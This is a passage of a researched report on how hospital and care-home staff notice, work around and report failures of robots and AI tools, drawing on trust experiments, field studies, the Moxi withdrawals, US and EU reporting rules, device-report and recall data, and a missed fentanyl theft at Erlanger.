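A robot that admits a mistake may help staff recover from it by letting them know that something went wrong and perhaps why. There is some evidence that admitting mistakes also restores trust. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant, and trusted it more when it openly communicated its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, found that a robot's expressions after an error partly restored trust, but people became less willing to give it work after as few as two errors.

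The same messages can also keep people using a robot they should stop using. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) provides an unintended example. In a simulated hospital, 16 online participants each chose 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. On its own, the robot succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, an administrator reported the error and the robot gave a denial, an explanation, or an apology with a promise. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how often each outcome left participants with high or low trust.

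| Outcome | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial preserved trust best, and the long explanation restored it best. These results are rough because there were 16 participants. The robot always gave some message after a failure, so the results don't show whether any message was better than none.

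Under the study's scoring, the trust seems to have been a mistake. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself and lost 100 when it failed, so sending it alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. Steering it earned 30 points every time. Participants with high trust still sent it alone at least 91% of the time, so a message that kept their trust high also led them to keep making the worse choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but an honest apology that restored trust would also have lowered participants' scores.

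In most experiments, politeness, warmth and apologies do little to make up for a robot's errors. Kumar and colleagues tested two robots on 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds, who rated a strict robot that made no errors above a polite one that did. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a warm robot, but its warmth did not reduce the loss of trust after a medication error. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) reports an experiment with 240 people in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three mistakes.

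A robot that fails can regain people's confidence by working successfully, without apologizing. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot moving objects and let them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, seeing the robot succeed was enough to restore its perceived reliability. Renewed confidence is reasonable if someone has fixed the fault, but a robot with an intermittent fault also succeeds between failures, so staff could regain confidence in a robot that nobody has repaired.

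What the robot tells staff may therefore affect reporting more than how sorry it sounds. The Berlin researchers concluded that any reasonable excuse seems to be enough, partly because participants liked the robot more when it gave one (4.3 out of 5) than when it simply kept failing to understand (3.5). The comparison is weak, because participants only heard about the failures in the first task but experienced those in the second. But if the conclusion is right, staff may accept an excuse such as "I'm new here", which doesn't give a technician something to check as "My map is not calibrated" does. One of the long explanations in the delivery experiment was that a staff member had already cleaned the robot's camera lens, and a nurse who believed that would see no need to report the failure.

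## Field studies of robots in hospitals and care homes

Researchers who spend days or weeks at a site can see who frees a stopped robot, how long that takes and whether anyone tells a technician. Their studies are much better evidence of what staff do after a failure than the experiments are. In the Berlin laboratory, an experimenter stepped in when care workers had repeated a question to the robot 15 times. No experimenter steps in on a working corridor, and the cart behind a stopped robot still has to reach the kitchen. However, field researchers have studied only a few sites and rarely count failures, so their work can't show how often robots fail.

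### Two robots in a hospital basement

The most detailed fieldwork comes from Denmark. For her doctoral thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) studied delivery robots at hospitals in Sønderborg, Aabenraa and Odense. She walked behind the robots as they worked, interviewed the people around them, and asked staff to explain their tasks while doing them.

The Sønderborg hospital had two robots, Prop and Berta, which pulled carts of dishes and cutlery through the basement. The hospital had installed them in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff the heavy pulling. During her visit in May 2020, Tornbjerg Eriksen interviewed 26 people, 16 of them kitchen staff.

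The kitchen's deputy manager described a robot's trip as seven simple steps, but the trip that Tornbjerg Eriksen observed had 28. The robot stopped when a porter drove too close to it. When a health-care worker then stepped in front of it, it stopped again, flashed its lights and repeated "Please step back". A kitchen worker with a cart of hot meals could not get past, and it was five minutes before the robot moved on. The robot was working as designed, stopping when anyone came near, but the basement was narrow and people came near all day. Only two of the 16 kitchen staff knew of some of the extra steps.

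Other stops lasted longer. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes staff leaving boxes and containers in the corridors without realising that these would block a robot. A robot that could not get round an obstacle waited for it to be moved, sometimes until its battery ran down. Kitchen staff could follow the robots on a tablet, but it showed only their location, not their status. Beyond a certain distance the tablet stopped showing the robot, and someone had to search the corridors for it.

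Staff who found a broken-down robot had to steer it back to its garage with a joystick on its front. If the joystick also failed, they had to connect a phone to the robot's Wi-Fi, open the developer's website, find the robot's map and list of trips, and steer with an on-screen joystick. Staff found this difficult and tended to call the supplier instead. One kitchen worker said that if the supplier didn't answer, they left the robots until the next day.

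No one at Sønderborg had the job of dealing with robot errors. The kitchen staff did it because they were the ones waiting for the carts. Eight of the 16 chose to do the robots' tasks themselves. Staff on the morning shift, who were mostly older, used the robots more because the carts were heavy. A younger colleague said she often fetched the carts herself in the afternoon because waiting for a robot took too long.

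The porters had no use for the robots and had to drive their trucks slowly behind them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms, poured food into them, or put objects where a robot was supposed to leave its cart. A kitchen worker who found a robot standing still therefore couldn't tell whether it had a fault or a porter had stopped it. This probably discouraged reporting, since complaining about the robot might have meant complaining about a colleague.

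*The Hospital of Southern Jutland in Denmark*, by the robots' manufacturer, Mobile Industrial Robots, gives a very different account of their work in the same hospital group. It says that staff now have more time for patients, and that a robot called Ejnar texts the department when it gets stuck so that staff can redirect it by phone. Both accounts could be true, because Ejnar was not one of the kitchen's two robots. But even in the manufacturer's account, the department's staff still have to help the robot when it gets stuck.

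### Whose job it is to free the robot

The hospital in Aabenraa had eight robots, and a technician with other duties answered the phone when staff had trouble with them. The robots were set up so that only one at a time could enter certain areas, such as the kitchen, while the others queued in the corridor. Many staff didn't know this and thought a waiting robot was faulty. The technician said that when someone rang about four robots standing still, he would promise to fix the problem and then often do nothing, because the queue cleared by itself after about ten minutes.

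His approach was sensible, but a technician who has learned that most calls are false alarms will be slow to respond to the real ones. Porters at Aabenraa commonly pressed the robots' emergency stop buttons to keep the lifts free, and from the corridor, a robot waiting its turn could look much like one that a porter had stopped or one with a real fault. The main consequence at Aabenraa was late dishes, and the one worker on the evening shift sometimes had a whole day's washing-up to do. Tornbjerg Eriksen learned most of this from 15 interviews, because building work had put most of the robots out of action during her visit.

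At Odense University Hospital, two robots carried blood samples to the laboratory, so a lost robot could have delayed a diagnosis. The technical manager responsible for the robots had built them on commercial robot bases. He monitored them on screens and aimed to start work on any error within five minutes. He said he could handle 95% of problems from his phone, even when he was in Italy. He had tested robots in the busy basement, decided they would not work there, and kept them on floors with wider corridors. Laboratory staff knew to call him and found the robots easy to use.

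Some failures still went unnoticed. Once, a robot drove into the laboratory without playing its usual arrival sound, and nobody noticed it. It stood there with its samples for about ten minutes until it gave a blast that one worker compared to a ferry's horn. The staff who heard it complained about the noise.

The smaller robot also knocked over a postal worker's parked scooter several times and scattered her letters across the corridor. Its sensors could not detect objects below a certain height. She complained to the children's hospital, where the robot started its trips, but the collisions continued. The technical manager knew about the blind spot but learned of the damage only when Tornbjerg Eriksen told him. He immediately changed the robot's permitted route, and within hours a member of staff was moving a handcart out of its way.

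The postal worker had noticed the failure, identified the robot as the cause and told somebody, which is more than most people in these studies did, but her report went to the wrong department. The manager's logs listed every trip, but a robot that can't detect a scooter can probably hit one and still record a normal delivery. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Odense University Hospital* quotes the same manager as saying that the hospital's robots had driven over 8,000 kilometres "without a single incident". He may have meant injuries, but a hospital thinking of buying the robots would still want to know about the failure involving the scooter.

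Tornbjerg Eriksen concludes that hospitals need both suitable corridors and a named person on site who looks after the robots. The university's summary of her work, *Robots in Hospitals May Create More Work for Staff* (Togeby, 2024), also recommends making clear who is responsible. The advice is sensible, but her comparison can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because Odense had both and Sønderborg had neither. The laboratory staff in Odense had also never carried the samples themselves, so they had no quicker method to give up, while kitchen workers in Sønderborg could always fetch the cart themselves.

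An earlier American study, by Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), comes closer to a controlled comparison because it looked at the same delivery robot in different units of one hospital. On medical wards, where staff had little tolerance for interruptions and the corridors were crowded and cluttered, the robot disrupted work and staff resisted it. Staff on the post-natal unit made it part of their routine. Boinot reports in *A robot as a co-worker?* that this unit always had a member of staff there to load linen onto the robot. The robot had both a calmer setting and a regular helper there, and again the study can't show which mattered more.

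Rasmussen and colleagues' review found that organisational problems were at the core of most barriers to using robots in hospitals. It includes a study by Søraa and Fostervold (2021), who observed and interviewed cleaners, nurses and doctors working around transport robots in a Norwegian hospital. Such studies examine how people come to accept a robot as part of the workplace, which may affect how they treat its failures. Tornbjerg Eriksen's literature review describes hospital robots that spoke in a local dialect, which made them seem clumsy but likeable. People who are fond of a clumsy robot may help it without seeing its clumsiness as something to report.

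### Care homes and the carer who keeps the robot going

*Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole and two colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona in 2023. The robot, Temi, is a screen on wheels that can talk, move around and make video calls. Ramirez-Nethersole spent about two days a week in the dining hall, where 30 residents could use Temi.

Two engineers needed most of an afternoon to map the room before the robot could move through it. The map worked only if the tables and chairs stayed where they were, which was fairly easy to ensure in a home with assigned seats. The engineers returned only twice to fix problems in person. Otherwise, a carer dealt with the frequent glitches, rephrased residents' questions so that the robot could answer, and sometimes programmed its side of the conversation from a distance. When the carer was busy, the robot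 did nothing for long periods.

One morning the carer switched the robot on and left the room to see how it would manage alone. A few minutes later a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie to come and turn it off, because it was following someone around and no longer responded to commands. The carer told the story with some amusement, and there was no sign that anyone was hurt. The colleague turned first to the carer, who knew the robot, because the engineers were not there and she could reach the off switch within minutes.

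The robot also had trouble with conversation. When residents tried to chat, it sometimes responded as if they had asked for medical or emergency help, and it left nearly all their questions unanswered, including one about why it didn't work. Staff stopped using it in the weekly music session because the organiser, who normally held residents' hands, had to stay beside the robot to operate it. By the end, it mostly stood switched off at the back of the room, and one resident thought it had been lost.

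Ramirez-Nethersole and her colleagues argue that the robot was never autonomous by itself, and that any independence it showed came from the carer, furniture, routine and machine together. The project's engineers saw the constant adjustments as normal for a young technology. Roughly, their view was that any new machine needs such help and that the need should shrink as the software improves. They may be right about the long run, but their view also meant that nobody on the engineering side had to treat the carer's daily repairs as a failure.

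Telepresence robots should need less help, because a relative drives them from home. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (2024), Ren, Wong and colleagues studied one model in four care homes and a hospital in British Columbia, Canada, from June 2022 to July 2023. The 22 staff they spoke to were mostly positive. A rehabilitation assistant said that if everything was running properly, the robot took up 30 seconds of the morning.

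When something went wrong, staff had to do the extra work. Relatives had trouble steering the robot back to its charging dock, so it had no power for the next call. Weak Wi-Fi cut off conversations. Reconnecting the robot in a new room took so long that staff preferred to carry it, although it weighed more than seven kilograms. People passing through cramped rooms could knock it out of its dock. A staff member once almost stumbled when a relative moved the robot just as she walked in.

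Relatives often discovered these failures first because they were trying to call. A resident with dementia might not know that a call was due, and a nurse passing the door would see only a parked robot. A telepresence robot's failure is therefore easier to notice than a missing alert that nobody was expecting, because someone outside the building is waiting to use the robot.

Staff relied on a few enthusiastic colleagues who knew the robot, so they had no one to pass problems to at weekends or after hours. One member of staff estimated that 80% of her colleagues did not know how it worked. A manager at one home suggested "a central number to call" so that staff would not have to find one of the main users. At another home, a coordinator asked one of the leaders to tell the carers about the robot. The leader agreed and suggested adding it to the care plan, and after that the coordinator never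 found the robot uncharged again. The remedy cost nothing and worked by making the robot part of somebody's job, though this is only one coordinator's account.

### The Moxi withdrawals

MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals in the US state of Washington, introduced Moxi delivery robots in 2023. At the peak of the trial, 14 robots worked in five of its hospitals. The fullest account, Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, draws on interviews with nurses at two of those hospitals and replies from MultiCare and the manufacturer, Diligent Robotics.

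At Good Samaritan Hospital, intensive care nurse Atalia Lapkin saw problems right away. Moxi got lost in the corridors, called for help when it had to press lift buttons, and went back and forth in front of the lifts, unable to select one. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually a human handler had to go with it, which Lapkin said became a running joke.

The nurses did not use Moxi for blood samples because they had seen it get lost between floors and feared that a sample would reach the laboratory too late to be usable. Staff would then have had to take blood again from a critically ill patient, which would have delayed treatment. The nurses had a safe alternative because the hospital already had a pneumatic tube system for sending small items between floors. One nurse said that they used Moxi most often to send sweets to other floors.

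A nurse at Tacoma General Hospital said the robot Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride up to the floor the robot was going to, wait for it to leave, and go back down.

Good Samaritan gave up the robot in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. Management at Tacoma General told staff in an email that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". By then, the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost stopped using the robot. MultiCare's spokesman gave a similar reason to the nursing site Nurse.org, saying that the cost did not match the robots' use. The Nurse.org article, *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, reports that the programme had ended by early 2025, but the Proof News dates are more convincing because Proof News gives one for each hospital and quotes the August email.

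Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, replied that MultiCare had been an important early partner and had helped the company "refine elevator integration". She said Diligent's engineers had spent an extended period on site, and that tubes and robots do different jobs, since Moxi can carry bulkier loads and make several stops. Her point about tubes is fair but doesn't address the complaint that the robot got lost. The rest of her reply suggests that the company knew about the problems with the lifts and was working on them. MultiCare said it had learned a great deal about what worked and what needed adjusting.

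Other hospitals have kept their robots. Diligent says that nearly 100 Moxis have gone to more than 25 hospital systems and completed over 1.3 million tasks. The Nurse.org article names Northwestern Medicine, ChristianaCare and Rochester General Hospital among the users, and reports the company's claim that it has saved staff hundreds of thousands of hours. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five confirmed that they still used it, and the other nine did not reply, so anywhere from none to nine of the 14 may have stopped.

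Continued use is some evidence of benefit, because hospitals pay a recurring fee for the robots. The number of completed tasks is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many trips needed a rescue or an escort, and a delivery of sweets presumably counts as much as a delivery of medicine. The hours saved would be more informative if the company subtracted the hours that staff spent helping the robots.

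The critics' evidence is also biased. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering researcher at Binghamton University, found 19 Reddit users who said they had worked with Moxi, all of whom were negative about it, but people with a complaint are more likely to post. The MultiCare nurses were in contract negotiations when the robots arrived and wanted the money spent on staff. Their union later published a mock obituary for Moxi. The lift failures were still real, and Thomaz did not dispute them, but MultiCare is a poor basis for predicting how Moxi will do in a hospital with simpler buildings. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that many hospitals are a patchwork of buildings joined by long corridors, lifts and stairs, which make a robot's job harder.

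### Pilots with helpers on site

Most of these robots had more support than an ordinary hospital would provide. Diligent had engineers at MultiCare. The Canadian researchers checked in with staff every week, trained them with quizzes and prizes, and brought them bubble tea. When staff at one home said two robots were too few and too heavy to carry between rooms, the team supplied three more. In Barcelona, Ramirez-Nethersole was often expected to help with the robot. In Odense, the scooter problem reached the right person only because a visiting researcher happened to be following the robot.

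These studies probably make reporting look easier than it is, because staff on a normal ward would have fewer people to tell. They may also make failures look more common, because a trial covers the period when a robot is new to the building. Researchers who stayed for several years could see whether rescues became rarer or staff merely stopped mentioning them. Tornbjerg Eriksen lists the lack of such long-term observation among the limits of her work, along with analysing the material alone and choosing participants partly because they were available.

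The robots have changed too. Sønderborg's robots dated from 2016, the care-home studies ended in 2023, and Diligent has since announced a new version of Moxi. Better navigation could prevent many of the stops described here, but it would not have helped the postal worker who didn't know whom to call.

All of these robots were also large objects that people could see and walk up to. They are a poor guide to how staff notice failures in a fall sensor or an automatic medicine dispenser whose alarm goes to a nurse in another room. If that alarm fails to arrive, the nurse has no visible sign of the failure, such as a robot blocking the corridor.

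### How coping with a failure hides it

Across these sites, staff rescued robots, escorted them, kept important work away from them, or stopped using them. These responses make sense to someone with patients to look after, but any of them can mislead managers or manufacturers about how well the robots work.

Rescuing a stuck robot gets the delivery moving again, so the patient or the kitchen waits minutes instead of hours. Afterwards, the log may show only a late arrival. The rescue takes time from the worker's other duties, and nobody records that time. This matters when hospitals decide whether a robot is worth having. The Local's *Robots put on scrubs and help out at Danish hospitals* (2019) reported that a waste-collecting robot saved staff at a Danish nursing home 48 minutes a shift. Five ten-minute rescues per shift would cancel out a saving of that size.

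**Escort** is safer still, because the person beside the robot sees a failure as it happens and can carry the load if necessary. It also improves the robot's results, because a handler who presses the lift button lets the robot complete a trip it could not have completed alone, and a manager who counts deliveries will see a success. The manufacturer may get a more accurate picture if the escort is one of its own engineers, but it may learn nothing if the escort is a kitchen worker checking that the dishes arrive, as Togeby describes in Denmark.

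**Restricting robots to unimportant tasks** limits the harm a failure can do. At Sønderborg, managers decided that the robots were not reliable enough to carry blood, so everyone responsible knew about the limit. At Good Samaritan, the nurses seem to have set the same limit informally. A robot that never carries blood cannot lose a blood sample, and its safety record can look excellent for that reason alone. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) support the official approach, concluding that robots in nursing are currently best suited to auxiliary and background roles. A hospital that adopts this restriction as a policy can review it when the robots improve, which is difficult with a rule that exists only among the nurses on a ward.

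**Quiet abandonment** removes the risk to patients, provided that staff have another way of doing the job. But a robot that nobody uses produces no errors to log and no complaints, so the only sign of a problem is a low usage figure, like the one in the Tacoma General email. A manager who sees only that figure could reasonably conclude that staff disliked the robot or needed more training, and might buy another model that has the same trouble with the lifts. The nurses who gave up on the robot could explain the figure, but the one who described the incident in the lift would speak to Proof News only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

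## Incident reports, recalls and documented cases

If nurses stop using a faulty robot without reporting it, people outside the hospital may never hear about the fault. A report to a regulator, a manufacturer or a safety organisation can warn other hospitals that use the same product. Reports also describe harm that no experimenter could ethically cause, such as a stroke during surgery. But they can't show how often a tool fails, because someone has to notice the failure, suspect the tool and write a report, which the law doesn't require for many failures.

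### Who must report what in the United States

US law puts most of the reporting duty on manufacturers. *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out what manufacturers and health-care facilities must report to the agency, which regulates medical devices. The rules for facilities cover hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres, but not doctors' offices.

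| Event | Hospital or nursing home | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Death that a device may have caused or contributed to | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Must tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | Must tell the manufacturer within 10 working days, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Must tell the FDA within 30 days |
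| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | No duty to report | Must tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Lesser malfunction | No duty to report | Must keep any complaint on file |

The manufacturer's deadline shortens to five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

Under these rules, therefore, a hospital that finds a dangerous malfunction before it seriously injures anyone does not have to tell anybody. The manufacturer would have to report the same malfunction within 30 days of learning about it, but it may learn about a failure on a ward only if the hospital chooses to tell it. In the earlier example of the renamed blood test, the software team could reconnect the test and close the ticket without breaking any reporting rule, even if other hospitals were running the same score with the same weakness.

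Staff can report a malfunction voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme for clinicians and patients. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year from all sources, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The FDA acknowledges that nobody can work out from these reports alone how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. Federal inspectors have found that about half of all events that harm patients, not just those involving devices, go unreported, according to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026).

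### Software outside device law

These duties apply only to medical devices, and much hospital software is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for administration and electronic records. It also excluded some clinical decision support, provided clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation. The legal definition of a device covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so an AI scribe sold only to write notes will usually fall outside device law, as will a robot that carries linen.

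General chatbots are outside it too. ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates risks to patients, reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) that clinicians increasingly use chatbots that no regulator has assessed as medical devices. ECRI asked one whether it was safe to place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it was, and following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. If a nurse caught such an error and reported it to the chatbot's maker, the company would have no duty to pass the report on to the FDA.

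Some of the most widely used hospital AI therefore falls outside the mandatory reporting system. A low number of official reports about AI scribes, for example, would not show how well they work.

### European rules and their postponed dates

In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to national authorities and issue field safety notices, which tell customers about a problem and its correction. National regulators publish these notices online (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

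Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk AI system will have to tell the provider "immediately" when they identify a serious incident, such as a malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission published draft guidance on such incidents in September 2025, with a template for reports. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider then has between two and 15 days to notify the national authority, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to another law firm, Jones Walker (2025). For AI in medical devices, reports of injury still follow device law, and the provider has to report separately under the AI Act only if the incident infringed someone's fundamental rights.

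According to the law firm Hunton, the draft guidance's list of possible malfunctions includes misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Performance drift would fit this list, but the hospital would have to report it only if it had led to a serious incident. If an alert for patient deterioration became less accurate and nobody connected this to a harmed patient, the problem would still go unreported.

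Hospitals don't yet have to meet the European Union's reporting duty for users of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main rules on these systems. Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include some software for triaging emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The postponed part is Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain both the users' duty to report and the test for whether a system is high-risk. The separate article on providers' reports formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect so far because the test doesn't apply yet.

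The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private hospital that bought a risk score in 2026 could therefore use it for years without the new duties applying.

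The July regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a status that can make an AI system high-risk. The definition now excludes AI meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient. Mondaq reports that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main regime for AI medical devices, so the rules could change again before 2028.

### What the US database contains

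The FDA publishes device reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) started from a list of about 950 authorised AI devices. Its final dataset covered 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and most of its reports concern misidentifications. The other is a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, which people buy for themselves, and its reports mainly concern wrong readings. Neither is much like the alerts, scribes and robots that ward staff deal with, so most of these reports are of little use for understanding those tools.

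The totals also don't show that the two products are worse than others. Babic and colleagues suggest that their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A low total can be misleading too. A platform that lets hospital staff follow patients' heart monitors remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Missing alerts usually go unnoticed, so two reports don't show that the failure is rare.

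Many reports lack the details an investigator would need. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. For devices in general, the last two figures were 22% and 13%. Location matters for AI because a model that is accurate in one hospital can perform poorly in another. Manufacturers sometimes asked the person who had complained for the missing details and got no answer.

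The categories can also mislead. Both reports labelled "death" concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither gave any reason to think the device had contributed. One "injury" report described a patient whose heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst, not its software.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices to test whether a reader could identify an AI cause from the report itself. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, while another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The total number of reports about AI devices is therefore a poor estimate of how many events the AI caused, and reading every report would only partly improve it.

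More recent reports have the same weakness. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports alleged that heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on how the data appeared on screen, and had told the FDA that some involved "user confusion". Even if Medtronic is right, a confusing screen may also cause a doctor to miss an abnormal rhythm.

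Performance drift doesn't fit the database, because each report concerns a single event. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't evidence of a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the tool gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a report about one patient couldn't show that. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in a tool's training data or in the conditions under which hospitals use it. This would help with known changes, but a manufacturer can't report a change in a hospital's patients that it hasn't noticed.

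### Why a rise in reports can't prove a cause

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the announcement, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It received at least 100 between the announcement and November 2025.

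The later reports describe at least ten injured patients. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed, and one claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

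The average rose from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. The reports don't include how many operations surgeons used the system for, so they can't establish whether it became more dangerous. The operation counts below are invented to illustrate how much this number matters.

| Period | Operations (invented) | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before AI | 6,000 | 8 | 1.3 |
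| Four years after, if yearly use stayed the same | 8,000 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Four years after, if yearly use grew tenfold | 80,000 | 100 | 1.25 |

In the second row, the risk of a reported problem is more than nine times as high as before. In the third row, with the same 100 reports, it is slightly lower.

Real usage figures still wouldn't show what effect the AI had. Staff may have become more willing to report TruDi after hearing about the injuries, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about a single incident. Other parts of the system may have changed along with the AI, or surgeons may have begun to use it for harder operations. To isolate the AI's effect, an investigator would need to compare similar operations with the AI switched on and off, and examine what the system displayed when each injury occurred.

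The increase is still a good reason to investigate, given how serious the injuries were. A hospital that uses TruDi can check an instrument's displayed position against anatomical landmarks without first knowing the cause.

### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or removes it from use. For software, the correction is often an update. Recalls are better evidence of a fault than individual reports, because somebody has usually examined the product and found something to fix.

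The most widely quoted figures come from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and delay or loss of function for another 44. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

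Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's authorisation, about double the proportion for all devices that reach the market by the same route, 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, and doesn't require a new trial on patients. However, only about 3% of all the devices studied had a recall in their first year.

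Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Testing on patients before sale might have caught some of the faults, but the link doesn't prove this because companies that publish validation studies may differ in other ways. Publicly listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which the researchers suggest could reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Such companies may also have more customers to discover a fault and more staff to organise a recall.

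Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, using data up to August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days (about 15 months). They also searched MAUDE and the field safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with each device. They found problems with use, meaning that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected, for 12 of the recalled devices, software problems for 11 and unexpected output for ten. A hospital that dismisses a nurse's complaint as user error may therefore be ignoring an early sign of a faulty product.

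The search found no report or notice in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their manufacturers may have found the faults through their own tests or from complaints they did not have to pass on, though a search by product name could also have missed some reports. Devices with a report or notice were much more likely to have been recalled (21 of 77) than devices with neither (22 of 826). Incident reports are therefore useful, but a hospital can't treat their absence as proof that a device is sound.

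Recall counts also leave out repairs that manufacturers don't call recalls. Lee and colleagues excluded ordinary software updates, so their figures would not include a dangerous error that a company corrected in its monthly update. Staff might also never learn that the previous month's output had been wrong.

### Missed fentanyl thefts at Erlanger

A disciplinary case against a nurse revealed the best-documented recent failure of a hospital's AI monitor. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* draws on a Tennessee Board of Nursing order about a nurse anaesthetist at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga.

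The hospital used Sentri7, software from the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer that looks for signs of drug theft by staff. Such programs compare records from electronic medicine cabinets with patients' charts. If a nurse takes out 100 micrograms of fentanyl, gives the patient 60 and records 40 as discarded, the figures balance. If the nurse records nothing for the remaining 40, the software should flag the gap for an employee to investigate.

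The nurse told state investigators that he began taking leftover fentanyl after operations in March 2025, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. On or around 30 June, colleagues in the surgery centre reported that he seemed impaired. His speech was slurred, he was swaying with his eyes closed, and his head nodded while he stood. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him.

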